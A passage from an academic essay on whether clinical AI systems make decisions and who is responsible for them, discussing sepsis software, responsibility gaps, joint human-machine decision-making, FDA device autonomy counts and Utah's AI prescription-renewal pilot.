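The medical example is less convincing. It concerns a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, intended for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause patients serious distress and expense. Matthias argues that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms, because the programmer made the less dangerous kind of error the more likely one. A human expert can't check each result either, because the system is meant for places that don't have one.

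But this example doesn't depend on the system changing its rules in use. People chose the balance between missed cancers and false alarms in advance, much as a hospital chooses a sepsis cut-off, and they can answer for that choice. Matthias comes close to admitting this by writing in a footnote that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

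The argument about lifts would apply to a ventilator that kept learning from each patient, but not directly to a model whose developers finish training it before they sell it. For that kind of model, Matthias's more relevant observation is that people can train a neural network to make distinctions they could not write rules for themselves, and can find out what it has learned only by testing it. So nobody chose the rule the network follows, even if it never changes again, and that is enough for the functional account.

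### What the clinician controls and knows

Sepsis treatment is a better medical example. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) examines the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London. The system reads 48 items from the patient's record and recommends how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give in each four-hour period. Doctors have traditionally treated septic shock by aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury, but the AI Clinician has no such target. Its developers trained it on past patients' records to avoid deaths, so nobody wrote a rule about when a patient should get more fluid. At the time, they had tested it only on past records, and no doctor had followed its advice.

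Habli and colleagues ask how far a clinician who used such a system would be responsible for harm to a patient. Many philosophers think people are responsible for an action only if they control it and have enough understanding of it and its likely consequences. The exceptions are people who lost control through recklessness or are ignorant through negligence. A clinician using the AI Clinician meets both conditions in the last step, when choosing whether to give the recommended dose. But the clinician has handed over the interpretation of the data, can't alter it while it is under way, and can't be sure that it serves the clinician's aims.

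Some of the ways this could go wrong are mundane. Patients lose fluid through their skin and breath, and the electronic record does not capture it. The software might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient when any clinician at the bedside can see that she already has too much. A clinician might ignore a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the software treats it as accurate. The AI Clinician also works from the patient's present state without accounting for how she reached it, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

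The clinician's knowledge is limited too. Even the system's designers often can't explain its recommendations. Doctors also treat sepsis in different ways, and ideas about the best treatment keep changing, which presumably makes a bad recommendation harder to spot.

Habli and colleagues argue that calling the system advisory doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves clinicians with two bad choices. They can take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the system adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly and have even less control and knowledge. This is too stark, since clinicians could look closely only at recommendations that seem odd, although that works only if the dangerous ones seem odd.

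Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, from the clinician to the developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions of accountability for what the system decides. Habli's summary for general readers, *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (University of York, 2020), calls this a moral responsibility gap and proposes that people decide how large a gap is acceptable and then keep reducing it.

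Habli and colleagues' argument supports the functional view only in part. They write about the decisions an AI system reaches, but also say that the clinician makes the final decision. These statements are compatible if the software determines the recommendation and the clinician determines the treatment. Their argument shows that the clinician did not determine the recommendation. On its own, it doesn't show that the software decided anything, because a process can be outside a person's control without involving a decision, as when a croupier spins a roulette wheel. A defender of the functional view has to add that the AI Clinician, unlike the wheel, selects a dose because of facts about the patient.

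### The junior doctor and the protocol

Defenders of the tool view trace a model's output back to the people who chose its data, its aim and its cut-off. The most awkward reply for them is that a clinician's decisions can also be traced back to the people who trained the clinician, but the clinician still makes them.

Suppose a junior doctor is treating a 70-kilogram man with septic shock. The hospital's protocol calls for 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, followed by a vasopressor if his mean arterial pressure is still below 65 mmHg. The doctor gives 2.1 litres, measures a pressure of 58 and starts the vasopressor. Everyone on the ward would say the doctor decided to start it, even though a committee chose the fluid dose and the pressure threshold. If whoever writes a rule makes every decision under it, then the doctor did not make this one.

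Few people would accept that conclusion. They would probably say that the committee decided on the rule and the doctor decided about the man. If so, writing a rule is not the same as making every decision under it, and by the same reasoning the people who built a learned model did not make all its decisions. The case for saying that the software decides may even be stronger than the case for the doctor, because the committee wrote the number that prompted the doctor to act, whereas nobody wrote one for the AI Clinician.

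Defenders of the tool view have a good reply to this parity argument. Suppose the man also has severe heart failure, which the protocol doesn't mention, and 2.1 litres might flood his lungs. The doctor notices, gives half a litre, listens to his chest and writes down why. In the morning, the doctor has to defend the choice when a consultant asks about it. Even following the protocol to the letter is a choice, because the doctor could depart from it, which a checklist that adds up three points can't do. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) makes a stronger version of this reply, arguing that medical decisions require a genuine capacity for moral choice and that a clinician's accountability can't pass to a system without one.

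This reply is effective when the system is a fixed score, but less so when it is a language-model agent, a program built on a large language model that can take actions, such as drafting orders, as well as write text. If the hospital gave an agent the same protocol and told it to draft the fluid orders, the agent could find an old heart scan in the man's notes that shows a badly weakened left ventricle. It could then draft an order for half a litre, adding that the full volume could put fluid on his lungs and that a doctor should examine him before he gets any more. The agent would have departed from its instructions and stated the same reason as the junior doctor.

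An agent can state a reason without having acted on it. The model might have arrived at half a litre for some unrelated cause and then produced a plausible explanation, as doctors sometimes do. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* holds that language models merely mimic rational thinking. The hospital can partly test whether the stated reason affected the dose by deleting the heart scan from a copy of the notes and running the agent again. If the agent now orders 2.1 litres, the scan made the difference. Staff could then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the man's name or the order of the notes, and check that the dose stays the same. They could repeat these tests hundreds of times, which is impossible with a junior doctor.

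An agent that passed the test would be responding to facts that really are reasons, including some that nobody had listed for it. It might still not understand why flooded lungs are bad for anyone, and a defender of the tool view who thinks deciding requires such understanding can still deny that the agent decides. But the defender can no longer set doctors apart by their ability to depart from the protocol and explain why. Pointing out that the hospital must have allowed the agent to depart from it doesn't help much, because hospitals allow junior doctors to do so too.

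The agent still can't answer for the order as the doctor must. It can give an explanation when the consultant asks, but it has no licence to lose and no money to pay compensation, and an apology from it would mean little to the man's family. This lack of answerability is the strongest point in the reply, but it is a point about responsibility. If deciding doesn't require being responsible, the agent could still have made the decision.

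### Deciding without being responsible

In ordinary life, deciding to do something does not entail being responsible for it. A confused patient who decides to pull out a drip, for example, isn't responsible for doing so. So one can consistently say that the AI Clinician decided on a dose and agree with Verdicchio and Perin that software can't be responsible for the dose's effects.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* could be right that accountability stays with clinicians even if it is wrong that only a moral agent can decide. Giubilini also separates the question of whether an artificial system can be a moral agent from whether it can be responsible.

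A hospital can still be responsible for a decision its software makes, although people sometimes resist saying that software decides because they fear it will excuse hospitals. Nurses who left a confused patient unattended would likewise be responsible if the patient decided to pull out a drip.

### Whether a harm can leave nobody responsible

If software can make decisions but can't be responsible for them, nobody might be responsible for some harms. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) argues that this happens in medicine. In its example, a radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record reports with high confidence that it is benign. The radiologist, who has perhaps disagreed with the system before and been wrong, defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant,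 and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have kept to the correct diagnosis.

Lang and colleagues still hold the radiologist partly responsible, but they think some of the responsibility a doctor would normally have is missing, because people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Doctors ought to prevent errors, explain how they reached a diagnosis, account for the harm their errors cause and stop the same errors from happening again. If nobody can tell why the AI misread this tumour, nobody can explain the diagnosis to the family or prevent the system from misreading similar tumours.

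People who deny that there is a responsibility gap often say that the radiologist did nothing wrong, because relying on a well-tested system meets the accepted standard of care. They argue that if a 2.5 per cent error rate is tolerable, so are the individual errors. Lang and colleagues answer that this assumes the accepted standard is good enough. Matthias had made a related point about lifts, that good average performance doesn't establish who is responsible when one goes wrong.

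Others, including Di Nucci, trace the responsibility back to whoever chose to use the AI. This works well for a hospital that has software run a lottery for scarce resources, since the hospital is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. But that hospital had already decided to leave the matter to chance, and the software only carried out the decision. The radiologist, by contrast, was still weighing the AI's judgement against their own to decide what to do.

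Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved volunteer to take on the missing responsibility, even though they are not to blame. The hospital and its staff would explain and make amends, and the developers would work on preventing and correcting errors. This seems a sensible way to arrange apologies and compensation. It helps less with explanation, because a radiologist who couldn't explain the AI's diagnosis before volunteering still can't afterwards.

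*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) denies that there is a responsibility gap. Doctors may not know exactly how an AI system will perform for a particular patient, but others can still judge whether relying on it was reasonable. The designer is responsible for the system's design and performance. If a patient is harmed although everyone acted reasonably, the case resembles an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug. A gap would appear only if the AI had enough agency, or something like agency, to sometimes be morally responsible itself.

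That last condition conflates agency with responsibility, whereas Floridi and Sanders hold that software can be an agent without being responsible. The comparison with an allergy doesn't depend on that condition, though, and it fits the radiologist fairly well. If a family asks why the radiologist trusted the system, "It had been right when I was wrong" is a reasonable answer. The comparison is weaker if the family asks why the system classified the tumour as benign. Unlike an allergic reaction, the AI replaced a judgement that a doctor would otherwise have made and explained.

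According to Giubilini, people can deny the responsibility gap only if by "responsibility" they mean owing an explanation. Much of the disagreement then disappears, because both sides can accept that the radiologist deserves little blame but owes the family an explanation.

A gap in responsibility would be harder to deny if nobody were using the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the tool view can't be applied to autonomous systems that may have no human operator. It suggests that governments and others will need a way to hold the AI accountable, or else someone responsible for it, such as an owner. In a hospital the owner is usually easy to find, and the more likely problem is that several people could be held responsible and each blames another. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, describes developers who claim that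 their systems are merely tools, deploying organisations that cite marketing that promised autonomy, and clinicians who are liable however they used the advice. The paper attributes this partly to the word "agentic", which developers use to mean multi-step planning and reasoning, and clinical staff use to mean automating a limited routine task.

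## The view that people and algorithms decide together

Defenders of the tool view and the functional view disagree about who or what makes a decision, but both assume that it is usually possible to tell. Some anthropologists and sociologists of technology argue that a decision often has no single maker, because clinicians, software, protocols and equipment produce it together. Many of them draw on actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and others developed to describe how people and objects jointly produce results.

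In the modest version of this view, many people and things shape a decision, so an account that mentions only the doctor or only the software is incomplete. In the strong version, the human and the algorithm together form a single decision-maker. A defender of the tool view can consistently accept the modest version but not the strong one.

### Thinking spread across a ward

The theory behind the modest claim is distributed cognition, which holds that thinking in a workplace is spread across people, places and things. *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process* applied this theory to emergency departments. The researchers looked at how the work was physically organised, how information moved between patients and staff, and which aids staff relied on, such as notes and electronic records.

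Sepsis alerts fit this description well. *The AI Colleague* describes a model at UC San Diego that tracks more than 150 variables for each emergency patient. After an alert, the nurse and the physician decide together whether to start treatment. The model doesn't make that decision, but it influences which patient they discuss and when, and either of them can cite it to win an argument.

A made-up example shows why it can be impossible to say how much each contributor decided. A dermatologist puts the chance that a mole is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at 4 per cent. The dermatologist takes a biopsy only if the chance is above 10 per cent, so would leave this mole alone. Then a program sounds an alarm, as it does for 90 per cent of melanomas and 30 per cent of harmless moles, so the alarm triples the odds. They rise from 4:96 to 12:96, a chance of about 11 per cent, and the dermatologist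 takes the biopsy. If the dermatologist had started at 1 per cent, the same alarm would have raised the chance only to about 3 per cent, too low for a biopsy.

There is no good way to say how much of the biopsy was due to the program, just as there is no good way to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. But this supports only the modest claim. The dermatologist set the 10 per cent threshold and combined the two pieces of evidence. A blood test could have provided evidence in place of the program, and nobody would say that the dermatologist and the blood test were one decision-maker.

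### Dermatologists and their "thinking buddy"

*Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) offers some evidence of the closer partnership that the strong claim needs. It draws on fieldwork in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals, for which van Voorst, an anthropologist at the University of Amsterdam, interviewed medical staff and spent time in their offices, canteens and staff rooms.

A Dutch dermatologist used a program that estimates the risk of skin cancer from photographs of moles. It rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. Its designers had presented it as giving doctors clear guidance, so van Voorst asked which percentage meant a mole should be removed. The dermatologist said it didn't work like that, and that an extremely high number was when "my work truly begins", because the doctor then had to find out whether the alarm was valid. After seeing one alarming result,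 the dermatologist zoomed in on the photograph, said something was off and asked to see the patient in person. None of the doctors could explain how they knew when to distrust the program.

Van Voorst calls this "collaborative tinkering". The philosopher Annemarie Mol and the anthropologist Jeannette Pols had used "tinkering" to describe how carers keep adjusting what they do until it works for a particular patient. Van Voorst extends the word to the software. A doctor who calls in a patient because of an alarm and finds nothing wrong may trust the program less next time, and the doctor's feedback helps improve the program. Van Voorst concludes that a "hybrid decision-making unit" of human and machine makes the decision, because each adapts to the other and they would probably have reached different decisions separately.

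The observations don't establish that people and algorithms decide together. The doctor and the program would have reached different results separately, but the same is true of a dermatologist and a blood test. The adaptation is better evidence, but van Voorst documents it only in the doctors. They had plainly learned when to doubt the program, but van Voorst describes no case in which a doctor's correction changed the program's later results. Doctors called the software a "thinking buddy" and told the screen that they didn't believe it, but this proves little because people also talk to machines that make no decisions. A cardiologist who spoke of negotiating with a "digital colleague" also said that a recommendation to phone a patient that morning didn't necessarily mean making the call.

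At a laboratory in Estonia, by contrast, software searched large sets of blood data for patterns linked to rare diseases, a job no human had ever done. The staff said that people should oversee the AI, but van Voorst never saw anyone question a result. They treated its findings as facts and based grant applications and articles on them. The head of department said, laughing, "Never trust us, always trust the machine." The programmer had built the software during a PhD funded by a pharmaceutical company, which had asked for a system to detect diseases it could treat or was developing medicines for. Staff seemed to be unaware of this or to have forgotten it.

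Van Voorst attended only one short meeting about the results, and doesn't claim that the software made errors. The laboratory staff rarely saw patients, so the case is little evidence of how anyone chooses a treatment. It does support the modest claim, because a company's commercial interests had shaped which diseases the staff would find, though the staff missed this. It is weaker evidence of a single human-machine decision-maker than the Dutch case, because Van Voorst found little tinkering in the laboratory, and people who accept whatever a program produces are deferring to it.

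### Psychiatric nurses and a violence score

Van Voorst finds a more hopeful example in *Doubt or punish* (Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, 2024), a study of Dutch psychiatric nurses. Chiara Carboni spent 50 hours in two acute clinics during a three-month pilot of an algorithm meant to predict which patients would become violent within 24 hours. Her doctoral thesis, *Uncertain Visions* (2025), includes a full account.

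The nurses already used a paper-style checklist, which gives a patient one point for each of six signs, such as confusion or verbal threats. If a patient scores three or more, staff are supposed to prepare for an attack, for instance by increasing sedation or isolating the patient. The nurses didn't much like the checklist, but they could adjust the scores to fit what they knew. One patient who had kicked a door and thrown an ashtray in separate incidents scored the maximum of six. The nurses thought this behavior was rebellion more than aggression. They gave the patient medication but later changed the score.

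The algorithm was meant to replace the checklist. It learned which words in nurses' notes tended to go with reported violence. These included "angry" and "colleague", probably because nurses approach aggressive patients in pairs. The reports were badly incomplete. For example, after a patient spat in his face, one nurse came back to the office, said "So gross!" and carried on with his paperwork.

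Each morning the clinics received a spreadsheet that ranked patients by risk. Over three months the algorithm flagged more than 500 cases in which the nurses' checklist score was below three, counting each patient once per day. Nobody can say how many of these flags were wrong, partly because nurses reported few incidents. But acting on all of them would have meant intervening more than 500 times when the nurses saw no need to.

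The nurses didn't act on the algorithm's scores. When a score surprised them, they looked for what the algorithm might have got wrong. One nurse, Josh, suspected it was counting the word "aggressive" in notes that said "not aggressive". He also pointed out that the patient at the top of one day's list had only asked to be kept apart from the group. Carboni and colleagues describe this as putting doubt back into the scores, because the nurses were used to asking whether a patient was frightened, upset by a visit or low on blood sugar before treating their behaviour as a threat.

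Van Voorst interprets the nurses' resistance as tinkering that feeds their expertise back into the AI, but Carboni's account doesn't support this. The data scientist had tuned the model without the nurses, who could only accept or reject a score. Carboni found that the scores played no part in decisions at the handover meetings throughout the pilot. The nurses and psychiatrists decided, and as far as anyone could observe, they would have decided the same way without the algorithm. If anything, the nurses were closer to working jointly with the old checklist, because they could change its scores.

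So the strong claim fails for the nurses and remains unproven for the dermatologists. It would be more plausible if a hospital had a fixed rule for combining the two opinions. Suppose the rule is to take a biopsy whenever the average of the dermatologist's and the program's estimates is above 10 per cent. If the dermatologist's estimate is 4 per cent and the program's is 20, the average is 12, and the patient has a biopsy that the dermatologist would not have ordered. Neither the dermatologist nor the program determines the outcome alone. The pair resembles the committee whose voting procedure commits it to a position that most of its members reject, which List and Pettit think can be a mark of a group agent. Even then, one might prefer to say that the hospital decided when it wrote the rule.

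In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) favour spreading clinical thinking across people and software, but they think most current "decision support" merely gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own. Putting a human in the loop of such a system appears to combine human and software reasoning but does not.

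### When many people could be responsible

The main objection to this view is that if a decision belongs to everyone and everything involved, nobody may have to answer for it when a patient is harmed. This problem resembles the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency together each feel too little responsibility to act.

Bleher and Braun (2022) take this danger seriously in *Diffused responsibility*. Their example is a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. An ordinary tumour board is a meeting at which oncologists, surgeons and other specialists agree on a treatment plan. The digital version is a neural network, trained on doctors' past decisions, that scores radiation, surgery and drug treatment and lists similar earlier cases. If its recommendation harms a patient, the cause might lie in the data, the training or how a doctor used the system. Moral responsibility could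 fall on the doctor, the hospital or the developers, and legal responsibility may be assigned differently.

Bleher and Braun call this diffusion, meaning that there are several candidates for responsibility. They argue that responsibility gaps arise when people manage diffusion badly. To manage it better, they want systems that people can monitor and control, a say for patients and staff in how these systems are designed and used, and procedures for handling faults, including a way to complain and perhaps a shared compensation fund.

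This view is a useful correction to the idea that learning software inevitably leaves nobody responsible. But it offers less help to a patient's family, because Bleher and Braun deliberately don't say who should answer for what. They think the division of responsibility has to vary from case to case and stay open to revision.

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, come closer to naming who decides. They point out that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests one person checking a machine, whereas hospital teams already oversee each other's decisions. Morgan and colleagues map this oversight in England and Wales using seven kinds of rule that the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in institutions of all sorts.

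| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example from clinical teams |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Who holds which role | Trainees work under consultants |
| Boundary | Who may join or leave | Doctors need training and a licence |
| Aggregation | How views become one decision | Specialists and patient confer; one consultant is named as responsible |
| Information | Who knows what | Seniors question juniors about their reasoning |
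| Payoff | Rewards and sanctions | Poor oversight can lead to an investigation |
| Scope | Which outcomes are possible | National guidance limits the treatments on offer |
| Choice | What each person may do | A trusted junior may act with less supervision |

Software fits awkwardly into several of these rows. A consultant can ask a junior doctor why they chose a dose, and has professional reasons to help the junior improve, but has less incentive to spend time training and checking a program. Morgan and colleagues suggest giving data scientists senior positions and a place in team meetings, so that somebody there can question the system's output. They present their map as a sketch and based it mostly on published literature. Relying on literature is a limitation because Ostrom was interested in the rules people actually follow, which may not be written down.

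Still, the map contains the best reply to the objection, which is that a team can decide together and still divide responsibility for the decision into named duties. In the National Health Service, each admitted patient has a named consultant, and the other professionals may remain liable for their own part of a joint decision. Responsibility for equipment can be assigned in the same way. Sokol and colleagues note that doctors rely on MRI scanners without understanding the physics because manufacturers and government bodies have taken responsibility for making sure the scanners work.

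For the skin-cancer program, the maker could be responsible for its accuracy, the hospital for choosing it and monitoring its performance, and the dermatologist for examining the patient and weighing the result. These duties mean little if those responsible can't carry them out. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists what a clinician would need, including time to assess the output and authority to challenge it. *Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a Lancet article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

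Dividing up the duties doesn't cover every harm. Bleher and Braun describe a case in which the software runs as intended and the doctors use it sensibly, but bias in the historical data leads to worse treatment for some group of patients. Everyone may have done their own job, so somebody needs a duty that covers the whole arrangement. The hospital is the obvious candidate, since it chose to combine these people with this software.

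A hospital can assign all these duties in advance without settling whether a human-machine unit makes the decision. Explaining a particular decision afterwards is harder if, as van Voorst says, it is difficult to tell who contributed what. Good records can reduce this difficulty. If the dermatologist writes down an opinion before seeing the program's score, and then notes what changed, a patient who asks why nobody removed a mole can at least learn whether the doctor was worried about it before the program gave it a low score.

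## How often clinical algorithms act without a clinician in between

Defenders of the tool view often also claim that hardly any clinical algorithms act on a patient without a clinician in between. If they are right, disputes about who decides are mostly about systems that advise a doctor, and the retinal program is an exception. The closest evidence comes from two studies that sorted FDA-authorised devices by how much each one leaves to the user. Their results don't fit the claim, but neither study measured how often algorithms act alone.

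### Two counts of authorised devices

In the earlier study, *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), David Lyell and colleagues examined 49 machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by February 2020. They classed 23 as assistive, meaning that the clinician still made the important decisions, such as the diagnosis. They classed another 12 as "autonomous information", meaning that the device supplied information on its own, and 14 as "autonomous decision", meaning that the device supplied a decision.

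In *Role of AI in clinical decision-making*, Fernando and colleagues (2025) applied the same three labels to 104 devices that the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023. They counted a device as assistive if users have to confirm or approve the information or decision it provides.

| | Lyell and colleagues (49 devices) | Fernando and colleagues (104 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 47% | 52% |
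| Autonomous information | 24% | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 29% | 21% |

The share of autonomous decisions looks lower in the later sample, but the difference is small. At the later sample's rate of 21 per cent, Lyell and colleagues would have found ten such devices instead of 14. Fernando and colleagues read the number of assistive devices as caution about letting machine learning replace human judgement. That is generous, because only 52 per cent of the devices were assistive and nearly half did something that no user had to confirm.

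### What an "autonomous decision" covers

Lyell and colleagues say a device makes an autonomous decision if it supplies the decision on a clinical task, whether a clinician or the device then carries it out. One of their examples is software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and changes the order in which radiologists read them.

Suppose eight scans are waiting, and the radiologist needs ten minutes for each. The software flags three of them as possible strokes and moves them to the front. Nobody confirms the flags before the queue changes, so the reordering is an autonomous decision, although the radiologist still reads all eight scans and makes every diagnosis. The patient who was first in the queue now waits an extra half hour. If she is having a stroke that the software missed, the delay could seriously harm her.

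The label therefore covers much more than closed-loop treatment. The stroke software, for example, does not treat patients. Few of the devices in the later sample could have been closed-loop, because 99 of the 104 used imaging data, and a device that adjusts oxygen or insulin normally works from a sensor reading. About 22 of the 104 made autonomous decisions, and at least 17 of those must have used imaging data, because only five devices in the sample did not.

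"Autonomous information" can matter more to a patient than categories with stronger-sounding names. Some heart-scan software measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat. If a cardiologist starts a certain drug only when the figure is 40 per cent or lower, and never repeats the measurement, the difference between a reading of 39 and one of 41 determines whether the patient gets the drug. Under these definitions, the software has still only provided information. The labels record whether a person has to confirm the output, so they are a poor guide to how much depends on it.

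Regulators also differ on what counts as autonomous. Heather Agler, a deputy office director at the FDA's centre for medical devices, spoke about autonomy at a military health research meeting in August 2026. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) described autonomous devices as able to perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". Agler's examples included insulin pumps that adjust the dose, implanted devices that correct an abnormal heart rhythm, and AI imaging systems that help identify abnormalities.

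The imaging systems are a surprising choice, because Fernando and colleagues would class many of them as assistive. But Agler presented autonomy as a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy, with no threshold at which a device starts to count as autonomous. One device on the slides follows a surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep them in view. It does this many times in an operation without anyone's approval, but the surgeon can see at once if it has moved the camera the wrong way.

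Agler also warned that an autonomous device might carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it. Whether someone can interrupt an error in time is a more useful test than whether a person is present. A surgeon can correct a badly aimed camera within seconds, but a patient who is wrongly told that their retinal test is clear may not find out for a year.

Officials in Utah, which is testing AI prescription renewals, have had the same difficulty. Slides on a state website list "defining autonomous AI vs assistive AI" among the gaps in regulation.

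### Why counting devices doesn't measure use

Even with perfect labels, a count of authorised devices would be a poor guide to what happens to patients, because each product counts once whether every hospital in the country uses it or none does. Suppose nine of ten products are assistive and each reads 2,000 scans a year, while the tenth is autonomous and tests 162,000 people a year. The autonomous product is 10 per cent of the products but produces 90 per cent of the results. If no one buys it, its share of the results is zero.

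The counts also leave out a lot of software that only advises. As Agler explained, software falls outside the FDA's definition of a device if it meets four conditions: it does not process medical images or physiological signals, it displays or analyses medical information, it gives its recommendations to a health professional, and the professional can independently review the basis for them. A program that reminds doctors about drug interactions could easily meet all four. Including such software would raise the share of clinical algorithms that leave the decision to a clinician, perhaps by a lot.

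Other omissions have the opposite effect, making autonomous action look rarer than it is. Both studies covered only machine learning, so they left out insulin pumps and defibrillators with simpler controllers, which treat people with nobody in between. Both also stop at April 2023. Almost all the devices in the later sample (103 of 104) reached the market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device, so the sample is unlikely to include new kinds of device. Agler told manufacturers that adding autonomy could move a device from the moderate-risk class to one that requires a more demanding application.

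Some newer systems may never appear in a count of FDA-authorised devices. Utah's AI prescriber, for example, is a chatbot, and in July 2026 an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

### Diagnoses that no clinician reviews

The retinal program acts alone in that no clinician confirms either of its two results, but what happens next depends on which result the patient gets.

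Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take the test, and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. If the program catches 87 of the 100 and clears 90 per cent of the other 900, 177 people are sent to a specialist and 823 are told to come back in a year. The specialist finds that 90 of the 177 didn't need to come. Nobody looks at the retinas of the 823, though 13 of them have more than mild retinopathy. So clinicians routinely correct the program's false alarms, but its misses usually stay uncorrected until the next test.

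In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for ChestLink, software that reports some normal chest X-rays on its own. When its confidence score for a normal result is high enough, ChestLink issues a final report without a radiologist reading the image. All other X-rays go to a radiologist as usual. When ChestLink reports an X-ray as normal, the doctor who ordered it still has to find the cause of the patient's symptoms, but does so on the understanding that the lungs look normal.

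ChestLink and the retinal program act most independently when they find nothing wrong. This makes commercial sense, because most people who take a screening test are healthy and clearing them saves the most work. The software's most consequential act is therefore to end an investigation, which is easy to overlook if one thinks an algorithm acts only when it gives a drug or changes a machine setting.

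### How a prescription renewal works in Utah

Utah's pilot goes further, because the software's output can lead to a patient receiving a drug. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) called this the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making", but it also quoted a state senator who said that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

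The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company during the pilot. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance.

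Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list. A renewal goes like this:

1. He creates an account, and an outside company verifies his identity.
2. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label is his.
3. The software looks him up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
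4. The chatbot asks what he takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether he has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about his other medicines, recent changes in his health and any blood tests he should have had.
5. The software compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It either approves the renewal or, if the case is complicated or the information conflicts, passes it to a physician.
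6. The pharmacy receives the prescription, marked as coming from an AI system. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

He can also ask for a physician at any point. In the four-stage scheme described earlier, the software gathers and analyses the information and selects the action, which a pharmacist carries out.

For the first 250 patients in the pilot, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each of the software's renewals before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month. The agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients in all, although some press reports give the figure as 250 renewals for each class of drug.

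The agreement also protects clinicians who serve only as the "named prescriber" on a renewal and have no contact with the patient. So in the last phase, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had never looked at the case.

### What physicians made of the software's choices

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. For the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

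Some reports put the agreement rate at 97 per cent. Both figures come from the state's data sheet, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, either the first or the second thought that the renewal was appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

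| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agrees | 655 |
| – only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| – neither agrees | 22 |
| Software passes the case to a physician | 280 |
| – physician thinks this was right | 193 |
| – physician thinks this was overcautious | 87 |

The 91 per cent is the better measure of how often a physician who checks the software will accept its choice. The 97 per cent could not have been lower than that, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 cases that the first accepted, and had questioned one in twenty, there would have been another 33 disagreements.

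However, a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal was dangerous. Doctors also disagree with each other about such decisions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the 9 per cent reflects differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the software. The slides also said the disagreements generally involved mild risk. An earlier status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit yet.

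None of these numbers is strong evidence, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had some reason to think well of the company's product. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

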